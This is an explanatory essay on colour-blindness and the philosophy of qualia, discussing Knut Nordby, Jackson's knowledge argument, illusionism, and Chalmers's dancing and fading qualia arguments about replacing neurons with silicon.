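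In the chapter *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), including Tononi, set out how this theory and the qualia structure programme could work together. They agree that matching judgements are only a necessary condition for matching experiences. They also raise a difficulty for the view that relations are all there is to a quale, which the mathematician Max Newman first raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's account of physics. If all we know about some things is that their relations form a certain pattern, we know almost nothing about them, because any collection with enough members can be arranged in that pattern. For example, 10, 9 and 7 could be the distances between a trichromat's red, green and blue, or between three villages.

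Tsuchiya and his colleagues appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a result from a branch of mathematics called category theory. According to the lemma, roughly, an object's relations to all the other objects in its category determine the object, except for differences that don't affect the structure. If this holds for colour experiences, we could learn what red is like from enough comparisons. The lemma is proven, but applying it here assumes that experiences form a category of the right kind, and the 93 colours in the experiment are a tiny part of what a person can experience. A perfectly symmetrical swap of colours would also leave the structure unchanged, so structure alone could not reveal it.

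Hendren and colleagues answer Newman by giving each quale an inside. On their account, red feels closer to orange than to blue because the causal structure of a red experience is more like that of an orange one, and the similarity judgements reflect this. They admit that introspection cannot reveal the inner structure of a colour, since redness just seems red and has no parts that we can notice. So they propose to work backwards from the judgements:

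1. Identify the small, densely connected groups of neurons that support colour experience.
2. Calculate the causal structure that each group would have when the person sees a particular hue.
3. Search those structures for a feature whose similarities across hues match the measured similarity judgements.
4. Treat that feature as what makes an experience a colour experience, with variations for red, green and the rest.

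This would explain why the relations between colours are as they are, which the qualia structure programme does not do. It would also, in principle, allow two people's experiences to differ even if their judgements matched, because the structures inside their experiences could differ in ways that the comparisons do not reveal.

So far it is only a plan. Nobody knows which groups of neurons are the right ones, the calculation is extremely demanding, and Hendren and colleagues call their notion of an inner structure for colours a placeholder. The third step also uses the similarity judgements as its guide, so it cannot independently confirm that two people with the same judgements have the same experiences. To test this, researchers would have to identify the feature in some people and then check whether it is present in the neurons of others. Even then, the comparison would depend on the theory's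 claim that the causal structure is the experience, which similarity judgements cannot establish.

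## Not knowing what one lacks: introspection, report and the knowledge argument

Similarity judgements can reveal differences in colour experience that people have never noticed in themselves. Many people reach adulthood without knowing they are colour-blind, despite seeing coloured things every day. John Dalton did not discover his own colour-blindness until he was 26, although he had good reason to pay attention to colours.

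### How late people find out

Almustanyir cites a Nigerian study in which only 19.2 per cent of colour-blind students knew they were colour-blind. Adults can be unaware too. In *Congenital Colour Vision Deficiency among Patients Attending Outpatient Department of Ophthalmology*, eight of 14 colour-blind patients, whose average age was 27, did not know. The study classed six of the 14 as totally colour-blind, far too many for such a rare condition, so its testing was probably crude.

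The figures on when people find out that they are colour-blind come mainly from the company that sells EnChroma glasses. In its *Unveiling the Hidden Challenges of Color Blindness in Education*, nearly half of the people surveyed had found out after seventh grade, when American children are about 13, and nearly 20 per cent in high school or later. EnChroma's *Can Girls Be Colorblind?* reports that 82 colour-blind women found out at an average age of 11, though 18 of them were over 15 at the time and one was 44. These surveys probably make discovery look earlier than it is, because they leave out people who still don't know.

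Even optometrists can have defective colour vision without knowing it. Trevino, Tichenor and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of congenital color vision deficiency on the ability of optometrists*, tested 55 optometrists at a conference. Fifteen had defective colour vision, and four of them had not known. Three of the four had passed a test with coloured dots and failed only a finer test, which measured the faintest contrast each cone type could detect. Their defects may have been slight, or they may have come with age, since older optometrists with normal colour vision also scored lower than younger ones.

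Part of the explanation is that colour vision often goes untested. According to the charity Colour Blind Awareness, about 80 per cent of British children have never had a colour vision test by the age of 11 or 12, although 75 per cent have had an eye test.

### Why nothing seems to be missing

A colour-blind person who uses colour words correctly gives others no reason to suspect the condition. When the person misuses them, people tend to blame vocabulary. Klein (2016), in *Confessions of a deuteranope*, recalls that his family knew his grandfather had trouble with colours, but thought the trouble was only in naming them. Klein coloured the sea violet when he was about three, but got a proper diagnosis as a teenager, when a flying school tested him and threw him out. People with the same defect can also confirm each other's mistakes. Klein and a cousin, who shared that grandfather, once marvelled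 at an orange-bellied parrot that turned out to be bright green.

Introspection doesn't expose the difference either. People can compare their experiences only with other experiences of their own. A dichromat looking at a bowl of fruit sees no blank patches where the reds should be, because every piece of fruit looks some colour or some shade of grey. Klein describes his world as "wonderfully coloured". Likewise, cDa29 is a woman who can tell apart orange lights that match for everyone else, and nothing in the experience of people with ordinary colour vision suggests that they are missing a distinction between those lights.

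Francis Galton (1883), in *Unconsciousness of Peculiarities*, writes that people see yellow poorly by candlelight but never suspect it, because they enjoy pictures nearly as much in the evening as by day. He also knew a man with some scientific training who had taken a colour-matching test and thought his colour sense was good enough for all practical purposes. The tester told Galton that the man could not distinguish a pure red from a pure green once their intensities were suitably adjusted.

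People notice the loss of a quality more easily than the absence of one they never had. The painter who lost his colour vision after a car accident found that colours now looked dirty and washed out. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist and lifelong achromat, wrote that he had never experienced anything of the kind. But people can miss a difference even when they are able to compare the two experiences. RH, for example, learned only in the laboratory that his two eyes saw colours differently.

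### Mary and the black-and-white room

People who do know what they lack can try to make up for it by study. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined someone who takes this as far as it can go. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she learns everything that science could ever say about colour and colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's knowledge argument uses her story against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical:

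1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see red and how it affects what they do and say.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. So some facts about colour vision are not physical, and physicalism is false.

Jackson later stressed that Mary also learns something about other people. She realises that they have had this kind of experience all along, and that her complete knowledge of their brains did not include it. Jackson eventually gave up the argument, but many philosophers still defend it.

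Nobody can know every physical fact, so nobody can test the story. Most people find it obvious that Mary would learn something. Nordby is the real person most like Mary, because he studied vision professionally and never saw a colour.

### What Nordby knew

In *Vision in a Complete Achromat* (1990), Nordby reports that his cones made no measurable contribution to his sight. He trained as a psychologist in Oslo and at first studied hearing, partly because his eyesight would matter less in that field. Colleagues who worked on the rods persuaded him to move to vision research.

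He knew which greys corresponded to which colours. Red looked nearly black to him, blue and green were middling greys, and yellow was a light grey. He also knew that these greys changed with the lighting. At his first school the teacher put up cards with the vowels in red and the consonants in black, and he could not see the difference. Early one morning, when the room lights were on, the vowels suddenly looked dark grey while the consonants stayed black, because lamplight contains proportionally more of the long wavelengths that red ink reflects than daylight does. From then on he used lamplight to tell them apart.

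When Nordby was about 14, he looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and saw its pattern turn nearly white. He hoped a few pieces of coloured plastic would let him work out the name of any colour, and even thought of fixing strips behind his glasses. This was the same idea as Maxwell's red and green spectacles for Mr X, but Nordby did not have the means to pursue it.

He had a thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colour and of the receptors, but wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Learning from art history what colours have meant to people did not tell him what they are like either.

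Nordby differs from Mary in ways that limit what his case can prove. Mary's eyes are normal and she lacks only something coloured to look at. If Nordby had walked out of her room, the tomato would have looked dark grey to him. He could never compare what he knew before and after seeing red, and the second and third steps of Jackson's argument depend on that comparison. His belief that he was missing something came from other people's talk about colours and from the tests he failed. The patients whose cones began to work after gene therapy come closer to Mary's position when she leaves the room, but so far they have reported only that red things look oddly different.

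Even the greys Nordby saw may not have looked like Mary's. He compared his vision to a black-and-white film, but he had never seen a film in colour to compare it with. Mary sees grey with a visual system that also has red-green and blue-yellow signals, which are in balance when she sees grey. Nobody knows whether grey looks the same to someone who has never had those signals.

### Replies to Jackson

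David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains the ability to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, but does not learn a fact. Gaining these abilities is like learning to ride a bicycle, which nobody can do just by reading about it.

Nordby could recognise red to some extent. With the right lamp he could pick out the red letters, and a coloured filter gave him a further clue, but he still did not know what red is like. Lewis and Nemirow must therefore mean the ability to recognise red by how it looks. A critic can reply that this ability depends on knowing how red looks and so cannot explain that knowledge. Lewis and Nemirow can appeal instead to the ability to imagine red, which Nordby's methods did not give him. But someone can know how a shade looks without being able to imagine it. A person looking at one exact shade of red knows how it looks at that moment, though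 a minute later they may be unable to picture it or pick it out from similar shades.

Another reply accepts that Mary learns something but denies that it is a new fact. A person can know that a glass contains water and later learn that it contains H₂O, which is the same fact in different terms. In the same way, seeing the tomato gives Mary a new concept of a brain state she had already studied, and she can form this concept only by being in that state.

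This would explain why studying did not help Nordby, since his eyes had never put his brain into the right state. He used colour words in conversation and had memorised the colours of his clothes, so he had the ordinary public concept of red. The missing concept would be one that comes from seeing red.

Jackson's defenders ask how Mary's new concept picks out the brain state. If it does so by how the state feels, the feeling seems to be a further fact that her science left out. Physicalists usually answer that the concept picks out the state directly, much as people can recognise a face without listing its features. Nordby's case can't settle this, because both sides expect him not to know what red is like.

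Daniel Dennett rejected the second step of Jackson's argument. He thought people find it obvious that Mary would learn something only because they fail to imagine what knowing *everything* would involve. In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she already knows what effect blue things and yellow things would have on her, down to her thoughts about them.

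Nordby's experience is weak evidence against this. He knew far more about colour than most people do, and that knowledge brought him no closer to knowing what red is like. But the knowledge he mentions is about light and the receptors, while most of the relevant facts are probably about how the brain processes the receptors' signals, and much of that is still unknown. He may also have failed for a reason that would not apply to Mary. Her brain is normal, so she might be able to use what she knows to imagine red, whereas a brain that has never received cone signals may be unable to, however much the person knows.

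### Are people who deny qualia like the colour-blind?

Illusionists, who include Dennett, hold that people are mistaken in thinking that their experiences have private, indescribable qualities that they know directly. Some of their opponents find this so hard to believe that they wonder whether illusionists have the same kind of experience as other people. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suggested half-jokingly in 1995 that Dennett was a zombie. Colour-blindness makes it possible to put the suggestion more seriously:

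1. A person can lack a kind of experience from birth, learn the usual words for it and never notice.
2. Such a person would be puzzled when other people called the experience obvious.
3. Some philosophers sincerely say that they find no such qualities in their experience, while others find them obvious.
4. If the two groups really had different experiences, that would explain the disagreement.
5. So people who deny having qualia may lack them.

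When Galton asked scientists about their mental images, many insisted that they had none and thought he was being fanciful. He compared them to colour-blind men who had not discovered their defect, and he was at least partly right, because some people do not form mental images at all. This condition is now called aphantasia, and researchers have found signs of it that do not depend on what people say. Most people's pupils narrow slightly when they imagine something bright, but Lachlan Kay and colleagues reported in 2022 that the pupils of people with aphantasia did not.

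Colour-blindness shows up even more clearly, on the anomaloscope and in the Ishihara test. Colour-blind people can check this for themselves by asking strangers, one at a time, to read the same page of dots. The strangers all report the same number, which the colour-blind person cannot see. Nordby once suspected that he could detect hues through an instrument by slight differences in apparent distance. Two colleagues tested him for a day, changing the hue while he tried every trick he could think of, and his guesses were no better than chance.

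It is hard to say what the equivalent test for qualia would be. If qualia help people to do something, such as telling colours apart, researchers can test for them, but there is no sign that illusionists do worse than anyone else at such tasks. If qualia make no difference to what people do, no test is possible. But then they make no difference to what people say either, so the disagreement between philosophers is no evidence that some of them lack qualia.

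A defender of the analogy with colour-blindness could say that qualia affect only what people report when they examine their own experience. The only evidence would then be those reports, which have simpler explanations. Many people who deny having qualia are denying that experiences have private or indescribable qualities, and would agree that tomatoes look red to them. People also change their minds about qualia after thinking about them, which is not how anyone becomes colour-blind. In *Qualia realists*, the blogger jacktlab describes going from near certainty that qualia exist to leaning towards illusionism after thinking about some cases and trying a card trick.

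In Dennett's card trick, a person stares straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card in from the edge of their vision. When jacktlab tried it, the first card was red but looked black, and the next was black but looked red. After a few more tries the cards looked neither red nor black, although the edges of the scene still seemed fully coloured whenever jacktlab wasn't trying to name a colour there.

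This suggests that the colour-blindness analogy can also be used against people who believe in qualia. Introspection can apparently lead people to report something that isn't there, as well as to overlook something they lack. In jacktlab's imaginary example, a patient whose cones don't work insists that he sees in full colour. He correctly calls grass green and bananas yellow, but he only guesses at the colour of unfamiliar cloth, and gives a different answer the next time he sees it. Illusionists think everyone is in a similar position about qualia.

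One commenter on the post replied that the patient is wrong only about what kind of experience he has. His claim that things look coloured is a conclusion about his experience, which anyone can check by testing his colour judgements. That he has some experience is not a conclusion of this kind.

Nordby met real people who made a milder version of the patient's mistake. A few achromats could read some of the figures in colour-blindness tests and believed that they had a trace of colour vision. They were tilting the page until the different inks caught the light differently. When Nordby covered the page with a glossy transparent film, they could no longer read the figures. Someone who saw the colours should have been able to read them through the film, so the test showed that they were wrong. A similar test for qualia would need an ability that a person with qualia would have and a person without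 them would lack, and neither illusionists nor their opponents have named such an ability.

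## Is the experience of red biologically contingent, and does that bear on consciousness?

Knut Nordby never saw red because his cones had never worked. With different genes he would probably have seen it, which makes it tempting to call the experience of red biologically contingent. That phrase can express four different claims:

- The genetic claim: whether a person experiences red depends on the person's genes and receptors.
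- The material claim: how red feels depends on what the brain consists of as well as on its organisation.
- The loose-link claim: the brain state that goes with red could have gone with another quality, or with none.
- The dispensability claim: a conscious being can lack the experience of red.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a dualist, who thinks experiences are not physical, can accept the genetic claim, because a non-physical mind that learned about the world through the eyes would still lack any information the eyes didn't provide.

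### Genes and receptors

The argument from colour-blindness to the genetic claim is short:

1. Red-green dichromats lack a cone pigment because of their genes.
2. Trichromats experience red when they look at a ripe tomato, and red-green dichromats do not.
3. The missing pigment explains this difference.
4. So whether a person experiences red depends on the person's genes and receptors.

The argument is weak where it assumes that dichromats do not experience red, since Broackes thinks most of them do. It is safer with achromats, because hardly anyone doubts that a tomato looks colourless to a person with no working cones. Seeing hues at all therefore depends on receptors and the genes that build them.

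This dependence is modest, since seeing red also depends on having light and something red to look at. Mary, in her black-and-white room, does not see red although her genes are normal. The argument also leaves open whether a dichromat's brain can experience red without signals from the eye. We also cannot infer the quality of an experience from the genes, since many deuteranomalous people seem to see fairly vivid reds despite a pigment that weakens their red-green signal.

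### Material and organisation

A protanope lacks a particular protein, the L pigment, and apparently lacks the experience of red. Without the pigment, the protanope's red-green signal is also always zero, so the missing experience could be due to the missing signal rather than the missing biological material. This weakens the support that protanopia seems to give the material claim.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by the number of its parts, the number of states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. By this definition the protanope's organisation differs from the trichromat's, because a signal that can take many values in the trichromat has only one in the protanope. Someone who thinks that only organisation matters to experience will therefore also expect the protanope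 to lack the experience of red.

To test the material claim, researchers would have to change the material and keep the organisation exactly the same. One test would be to replace a trichromat's colour-processing neurons with silicon circuits that turned every input into the same output as before. This would be a better test than changing the eye, since few people think that the quality of red resides in a cone pigment.

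| Person | Difference in material | Difference in organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Protanope | M pigment where L pigment should be | red-green signal always zero |
| Painter with cerebral achromatopsia | damaged brain tissue | lost connections |
| Pseudonormal man | usual pigments in exchanged cones | depends on how the brain sorts its signals |
| Trichromat with silicon colour circuits | silicon instead of neurons | none |

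Only the silicon case could separate the two factors, but an experimenter would learn nothing by carrying it out. Whether the quality had survived, changed or disappeared, the patient would call tomatoes red, pass the Ishihara test and insist that nothing was different, because all of this behaviour follows from the organisation.

The case may also be impossible. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that even a functionalist can reject the usual view that very different materials could support minds like ours. If the organisation that matters includes things that only living cells do, no silicon circuit could replace a neuron without changing that organisation. Chalmers answers a similar worry by saying that his view concerns only systems that share an organisation. If no silicon system can share ours, silicon is irrelevant to his view.

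### Dancing qualia

Chalmers tries to settle the question by argument instead. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation, in corresponding states, have the same kind of experience. His "dancing qualia" argument starts by supposing that this is false:

1. You see an apple as red. A silicon counterpart with your exact organisation sees it as blue.
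2. Imagine a series of people between you and the counterpart, each with a tenth more of the brain replaced by silicon. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so two neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences.
3. Take the neighbour with less silicon and install the other's extra silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the circuit in control.
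4. Flipping the switch changes this person's experience, say from red to blue.
5. The organisation stays the same, so the person says, does and judges exactly what they would have if nobody had touched the switch.
6. The experience can therefore change back and forth in front of someone who is paying full attention and who notices nothing.
7. This is so implausible that we should reject the supposition that the counterpart sees blue.

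The argument depends on the premise that a rational person who is paying attention would notice a large change in experience. In many real cases, people fail to notice such changes. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020), 160 people wore virtual-reality headsets and looked around filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal. During one scene, the program slowly removed the colour from everything outside a circle around the person's point of gaze. The surroundings then stayed grey for eight seconds.

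When the coloured circle had a radius of 10 degrees, which is less than 5 per cent of the visual field, almost a third of the participants did not notice that the surroundings had turned grey. The share who missed the change rose to half at 17.5 degrees, 65 per cent at 25 degrees and 83 per cent at 32.5 degrees. But everyone could see the grey surroundings clearly once the researchers pointed them out. Another 20 people who were watching for the change could detect it until the coloured circle reached about 37.5 degrees.

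These results fit Chalmers's premise better than they first seem to. He allows that people may miss changes they are not attending to, and Cohen and colleagues' participants missed much less when they directed their attention outwards. Similarly, RH had never noticed that his eyes saw colours differently but could describe the difference once the experimenters gave him the right comparison, whereas the person with the switch could never notice, however good the test.

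It is also unclear whether the participants' experience changed at all. *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish, 2025) describes a viewer who doesn't notice a car in a picture turning from red to green. If the viewer's quale has changed, then people can be wrong about their qualia. If it stays red until the viewer notices, then qualia depend on the reactions they are supposed to cause. Some evidence suggests that memory affects what people notice. In an experiment reported in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), a third of those who had just seen a neighbouring part of a familiar scene noticed that the surroundings had lost their colour, while none of those who had seen a plain grey image did. Each group had six people, so this was probably two people against none, which could easily be chance.

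A more serious difficulty is that real experiments cannot test the premise in the form Chalmers needs. When people notice a colour change, the change affects the parts of the brain that produce judgements and reports. The switch prevents any such effect by design, since the new circuit sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the old one would have sent. Every ordinary case of noticing a change in experience also involves a change in organisation, so this evidence has the same flaw as the evidence from colour-blindness.

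Chalmers replies that if we give up the premise, our own qualia might be dancing all the time. Molecules in the brain are constantly moving and being replaced, and he sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter when these changes do not. But a defender of the material claim can draw a principled line between kinds of material, though it may be in the wrong place. A river remains water while its molecules come and go, but it would not if alcohol replaced them.

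van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, object that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the system with its original visual cortex CarboBob and the one with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences the switch from one to the other. Noticing a change requires some memory of the earlier experience. If SiliBob's memory of the apple a moment ago depends on the silicon cortex too, he may remember it as blue.

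This objection removes the apparent contradiction, but it also makes memory very unreliable. CarboBob saw red a second ago, and SiliBob, who has the same body and most of the same brain, is sure he was seeing blue then. Chalmers can still reply that minds are unlikely to work this way. His argument also doesn't exclude small differences. Two shades of dark red may have several shades between them that no one can tell from their neighbours, and a switch between such neighbours would go unnoticed anyway. Mogensen (2025) says in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now thinks his fading qualia argument is the stronger of the two.

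The dancing qualia argument counts against the claim that experiencing red depends on what the visual system is made of, but doesn't refute it. If Chalmers is right, an artificial trichromat with our functional organisation would see red, and a protanope lacks red because a signal is missing, regardless of what material would carry it.

### Could the link have been different?

Even if organisation fixes the quality of every experience in our world, the connection might have been different. Colour-blindness does not show this. The same tomato looks red to one person and some other way to another, but their brains are in different states when they look at it, so their experiences could differ even if each brain state were tied to one quality by necessity. To show that the connection could have been different, colour-blindness would have to provide two people in the same brain state who have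 different experiences, and it never does.

Ross constructs such a case by changing Block's story of a patient whose red and green a surgeon swapped. In Ross's version, the surgeon finds years later that the patient's brain has undone the operation, but tomatoes still look green to the patient. If we can accept this story, the quality of an experience is separate from the state of the brain. However, the only evidence in the story that tomatoes still look green is the patient's report, which the brain produces. If the whole brain had returned to its earlier state, the patient would say that tomatoes look red. If only the colour areas had, a difference elsewhere in the brain, perhaps in memory, could explain the report.

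Gibbons (2005), in *Qualia*, argues that a swap in how things seem is impossible. In his example of a supposed swap, Laverne and Shirley learned colour words from the same objects, so "red" means the same to both. In strange lighting, each says that a fire hydrant seems red to her. Each is sincere and in a good position to know her own mind, so both statements are true. Gibbons concludes that the hydrant seems the same colour to both, which contradicts the story of the swap.

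A similar argument would prove too much about colour-blind people, since a protanope may also sincerely say that a hydrant seems red, having learned the word from the same hydrants. Gibbons avoids this by stipulating that neither woman is colour-blind and that both are as good as anyone at judging which things share a colour. But if the everyday phrase "seems red" depends on such abilities, two people might share the abilities while their qualia differ. Gibbons leaves that possibility open and argues only that our ideas about how things seem give us no reason to believe in it.

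Chalmers accepts a version of the loose-link claim. He thinks that organisation determines experience by a law of nature, and that the laws could have been different without contradiction. Mogensen describes a rival view on which an experience is a particular pattern of activity in neural tissue, as water is H₂O, so the activity could not occur without the experience in any possible world. Colour-blind people live under the same natural laws as everyone else, so studying them can't show what would have happened under different ones.

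### What a protanope lacks

Philosophers who agree that a protanope has no experience of red when looking at a ripe tomato still disagree about what is missing.

Identity theorists hold that experiencing red is a kind of brain activity, so the protanope lacks that activity. Whether his brain could still produce it is a question for neuroscience. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, contrasts this kind of physicalism, which identifies consciousness with whatever fills a certain role, with functionalism, which identifies it with the role itself. As Ross explains, Sydney Shoemaker combined the two by giving a functional account of how alike experiences are but identifying each colour quality with a state of the nervous system. Critics object that no description of neurons explains why their activity feels like red instead of green.

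For functionalists, the protanope lacks a state with the full causal role of seeing red, but he may have a state that plays parts of that role. He calls tomatoes red, and the colour-blind men in Jonauskaite and colleagues' study associated red with the same emotions as other men did. But he has no state that tomatoes cause and that the greens he confuses with them do not. Functionalists have to decide which parts of the role matter most, and they can accept that a person may only partly lack the experience of red.

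Representationalists hold that the protanope's vision does not represent the tomato as red, though he may know from other sources that it is. On Byrne and Hilbert's revised view, his vision represents the tomato only as yellowish. Representationalists could easily accept Broackes's guess, because a protanope whose visual system worked out redness from changes in the light would represent red with two types of cone.

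Structuralists think that an experience gets its quality from its similarities to other experiences. Ross attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Austen Clark, who wanted to explain these similarities by how the nervous system works. On such a view, a protanope lacks some of a trichromat's colour experiences, and his experiences of yellow and blue also differ from a trichromat's.

Gene therapy could test structuralism. If an adult dichromat gained a red-green signal in one eye and a new hue along with it, structuralism implies that lemons and the sky should also look different through that eye. An identity theorist would expect them to look the same as before if the relevant brain activity had not changed. RH's matches between his eyes are already some evidence against structuralism.

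Illusionists deny that anyone has a private inner red, so the protanope can't be missing one. On Frankish's account, a stimulus becomes conscious when it sets off reactions across many systems in the brain, including those for emotion, memory and speech. Seeing yellow is the whole pattern of reactions that yellow things usually cause. It seems like a simple quality because the brain represents the pattern in a simplified way. Frankish says that colour-blind people have "markedly different reactions to certain colors", so the protanope's loss is still real on his account.

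Jonauskaite and colleagues' results are awkward for the part of this account that concerns emotions, but Frankish could answer that the important reactions are fast and automatic, while the men may have learned their answers. Dennett, whose ideas Frankish develops, called the subject of qualia "a tormented snarl of increasingly convoluted and bizarre thought experiments" and proposed starting again almost from scratch.

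| Position | Could stimulating the protanope's brain make him experience red? | Does yellow look the same to him as to a trichromat? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Yes, if his brain can still produce the right activity | Yes, if the activity is the same |
| Functionalism | Only if he has a state with enough of red's usual role | Roughly, if its role is similar |
| Representationalism | Only if the resulting state represents red | No, on Byrne and Hilbert's revised view |
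| Structuralism | Only if it supplies the missing dimension | No |
| Illusionism | Yes, if it sets off the usual reactions | Only as far as his reactions are the same |

Stimulating a lifelong dichromat's brain would not decide between these positions, because he could not know whether any new colour he saw was red.

### Is a colour-blind person less conscious?

On all of these accounts, the protanope has experiences. The argument for the dispensability claim is that red-green dichromats are conscious but do not experience red, so a being can be conscious without experiencing red. Broackes would again dispute the premise that dichromats do not experience red, but the argument works at least as well for achromats, who experience no hues at all. Nordby, an achromat, saw only greys, yet he wrote a detailed account of what seeing was like for him.

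Lacking red would make people less conscious only if consciousness increased with the number of qualities a person can experience. That would have strange results. A deuteranope would be more conscious than a protanope, who can distinguish fewer colours. cDa29, who can tell apart orange lights that look the same to other people, would be more conscious than nearly everyone. Trichromats would become less conscious in very dim light, where they rely on rods and see almost no colour.

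We can avoid these results by distinguishing being conscious at all from the range of things a person is conscious of. Dreamless sleep takes away all experience, whereas colour-blindness only narrows its range. Chalmers mentions both that experience fades as a person falls asleep and that a dog's experience of colour is poorer than ours because its eyes and brain distinguish fewer colours. A dog can be wide awake and still have this narrower range of colour experience.

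The range of a person's experience is connected to whether they are conscious, because someone whose range shrank to nothing would have no experience left. But a smaller range isn't always a partial loss of consciousness. Someone who gives away most of their books still owns books, and stops owning any only when the last one goes. Nordby was conscious of fewer things than other people, but this doesn't mean he was less conscious. He couldn't see that the vowels his teacher wrote were red, just as someone facing the wall can't see what is written on the blackboard.

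The number of hues a person can see also doesn't measure how rich their experience is overall. Nordby noticed changes in the grey of red ink that trichromats usually ignore, and his hearing was as much a part of his experience as his sight. Nobody has a scale for comparing a range of greys and sounds with a range of colours.

### From one missing quality to none

If a person can lack red without noticing, perhaps someone could lack every quality and still talk like the rest of us. The argument would run as follows:

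1. Some people lack red, and behave almost normally.
2. Achromats lack all hues, and also live fairly normal lives.
3. Every other quality, such as the feel of a pain or the sound of a bell, could be missing in the same way.
4. So all of them could be missing at once from a person who behaves normally.

Even if each quality could be missing by itself, it wouldn't follow that all of them could be missing together. An orchestra can play without any one of its players, but not without all of them. The premises also describe people whose behaviour is only almost normal, since protanopes and achromats both fail colour tests. Each loss takes away some ability, so a person who lost every quality in the same way would be unable to see, hear or feel anything.

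A colour-blind person also differs from a being with no experiences in having another experience in place of red.

Philosophers who believe in "absent qualia" therefore need a different kind of case, in which the whole organisation remains and experience disappears. In the best known one, Block imagined the population of China taking over the work of a brain, with each person passing signals to others as a neuron does. He found it bizarre to suppose that this arrangement would have experiences of its own. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a mass of about a hundred billion neurons to have experiences, but brains do. Colour-blindness can't support Block's case, because nobody has ever lost a hue and kept the organisation that goes with it.

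Chalmers's main reply is his "fading qualia" argument. He imagines replacing a man's neurons with silicon one at a time, and supposes that the final robot has no experience. The man's experience must either disappear suddenly when a single neuron is replaced or fade gradually. If it fades, then at some intermediate stage the man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, watches a basketball game and sees faint pink where he used to see bright red. Joe still says that the uniforms are bright red, and he judges that he sees many shades of red when most of them look the same to him. Chalmers thinks that a rational, conscious person could not be so wrong about his own experience.

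A protanope who doesn't know he is colour-blind is wrong mainly about how his experience compares with other people's. When he says that two lights look alike to him, he is right, and any test will confirm it. No colour-blind person makes Joe's kind of mistake. Joe would say that two shades of red look different, and would sort them perfectly, although they looked the same to him.

Anomalous trichromats may call the strongest red they know "intense" however faint it looks to them. If Joe's reds had looked faint to him from birth, he might be using "bright red" in the same way, and his error would be smaller than Chalmers suggests. The missing distinctions between shades would still be a problem.

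Anton syndrome, in which blind people insist they can see, is a closer match. Chalmers sets such cases aside because these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Mogensen reports Block's 2023 objection that this assumes the point at issue. Joe's reasoning counts as unimpaired because it has the same organisation as a normal person's, but if he is wrong about everything he sees, his introspection is failing badly. Mogensen finds the objection fair but still thinks there is something bizarre about Joe.

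Mogensen's own reply is that Joe never sees pink. If a bronze statue of Aristotle were replaced with gold one tiny piece at a time, at some point there would be no clear answer to whether it was still a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of someone else. If experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, replacing neurons might work the same way. The pattern would stay the same while it became less and less clear whether it was brain activity. It would be indeterminate whether Joe had the original vivid experience or none, but he would not have a faded experience to be wrong about.

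This reply requires two disputed assumptions, that there can be borderline cases of consciousness and that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find borderline consciousness hard to accept. Mogensen answers that a sharp boundary is just as hard to accept, because conscious creatures must have evolved gradually from non-conscious ones.

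If he is right, the fading qualia argument leaves open whether a silicon copy of a trichromat would experience anything. If the copy had no experience, its condition would be unlike colour-blindness, because the painter who lost his colour vision noticed the loss, while nobody in Mogensen's series would ever report one.
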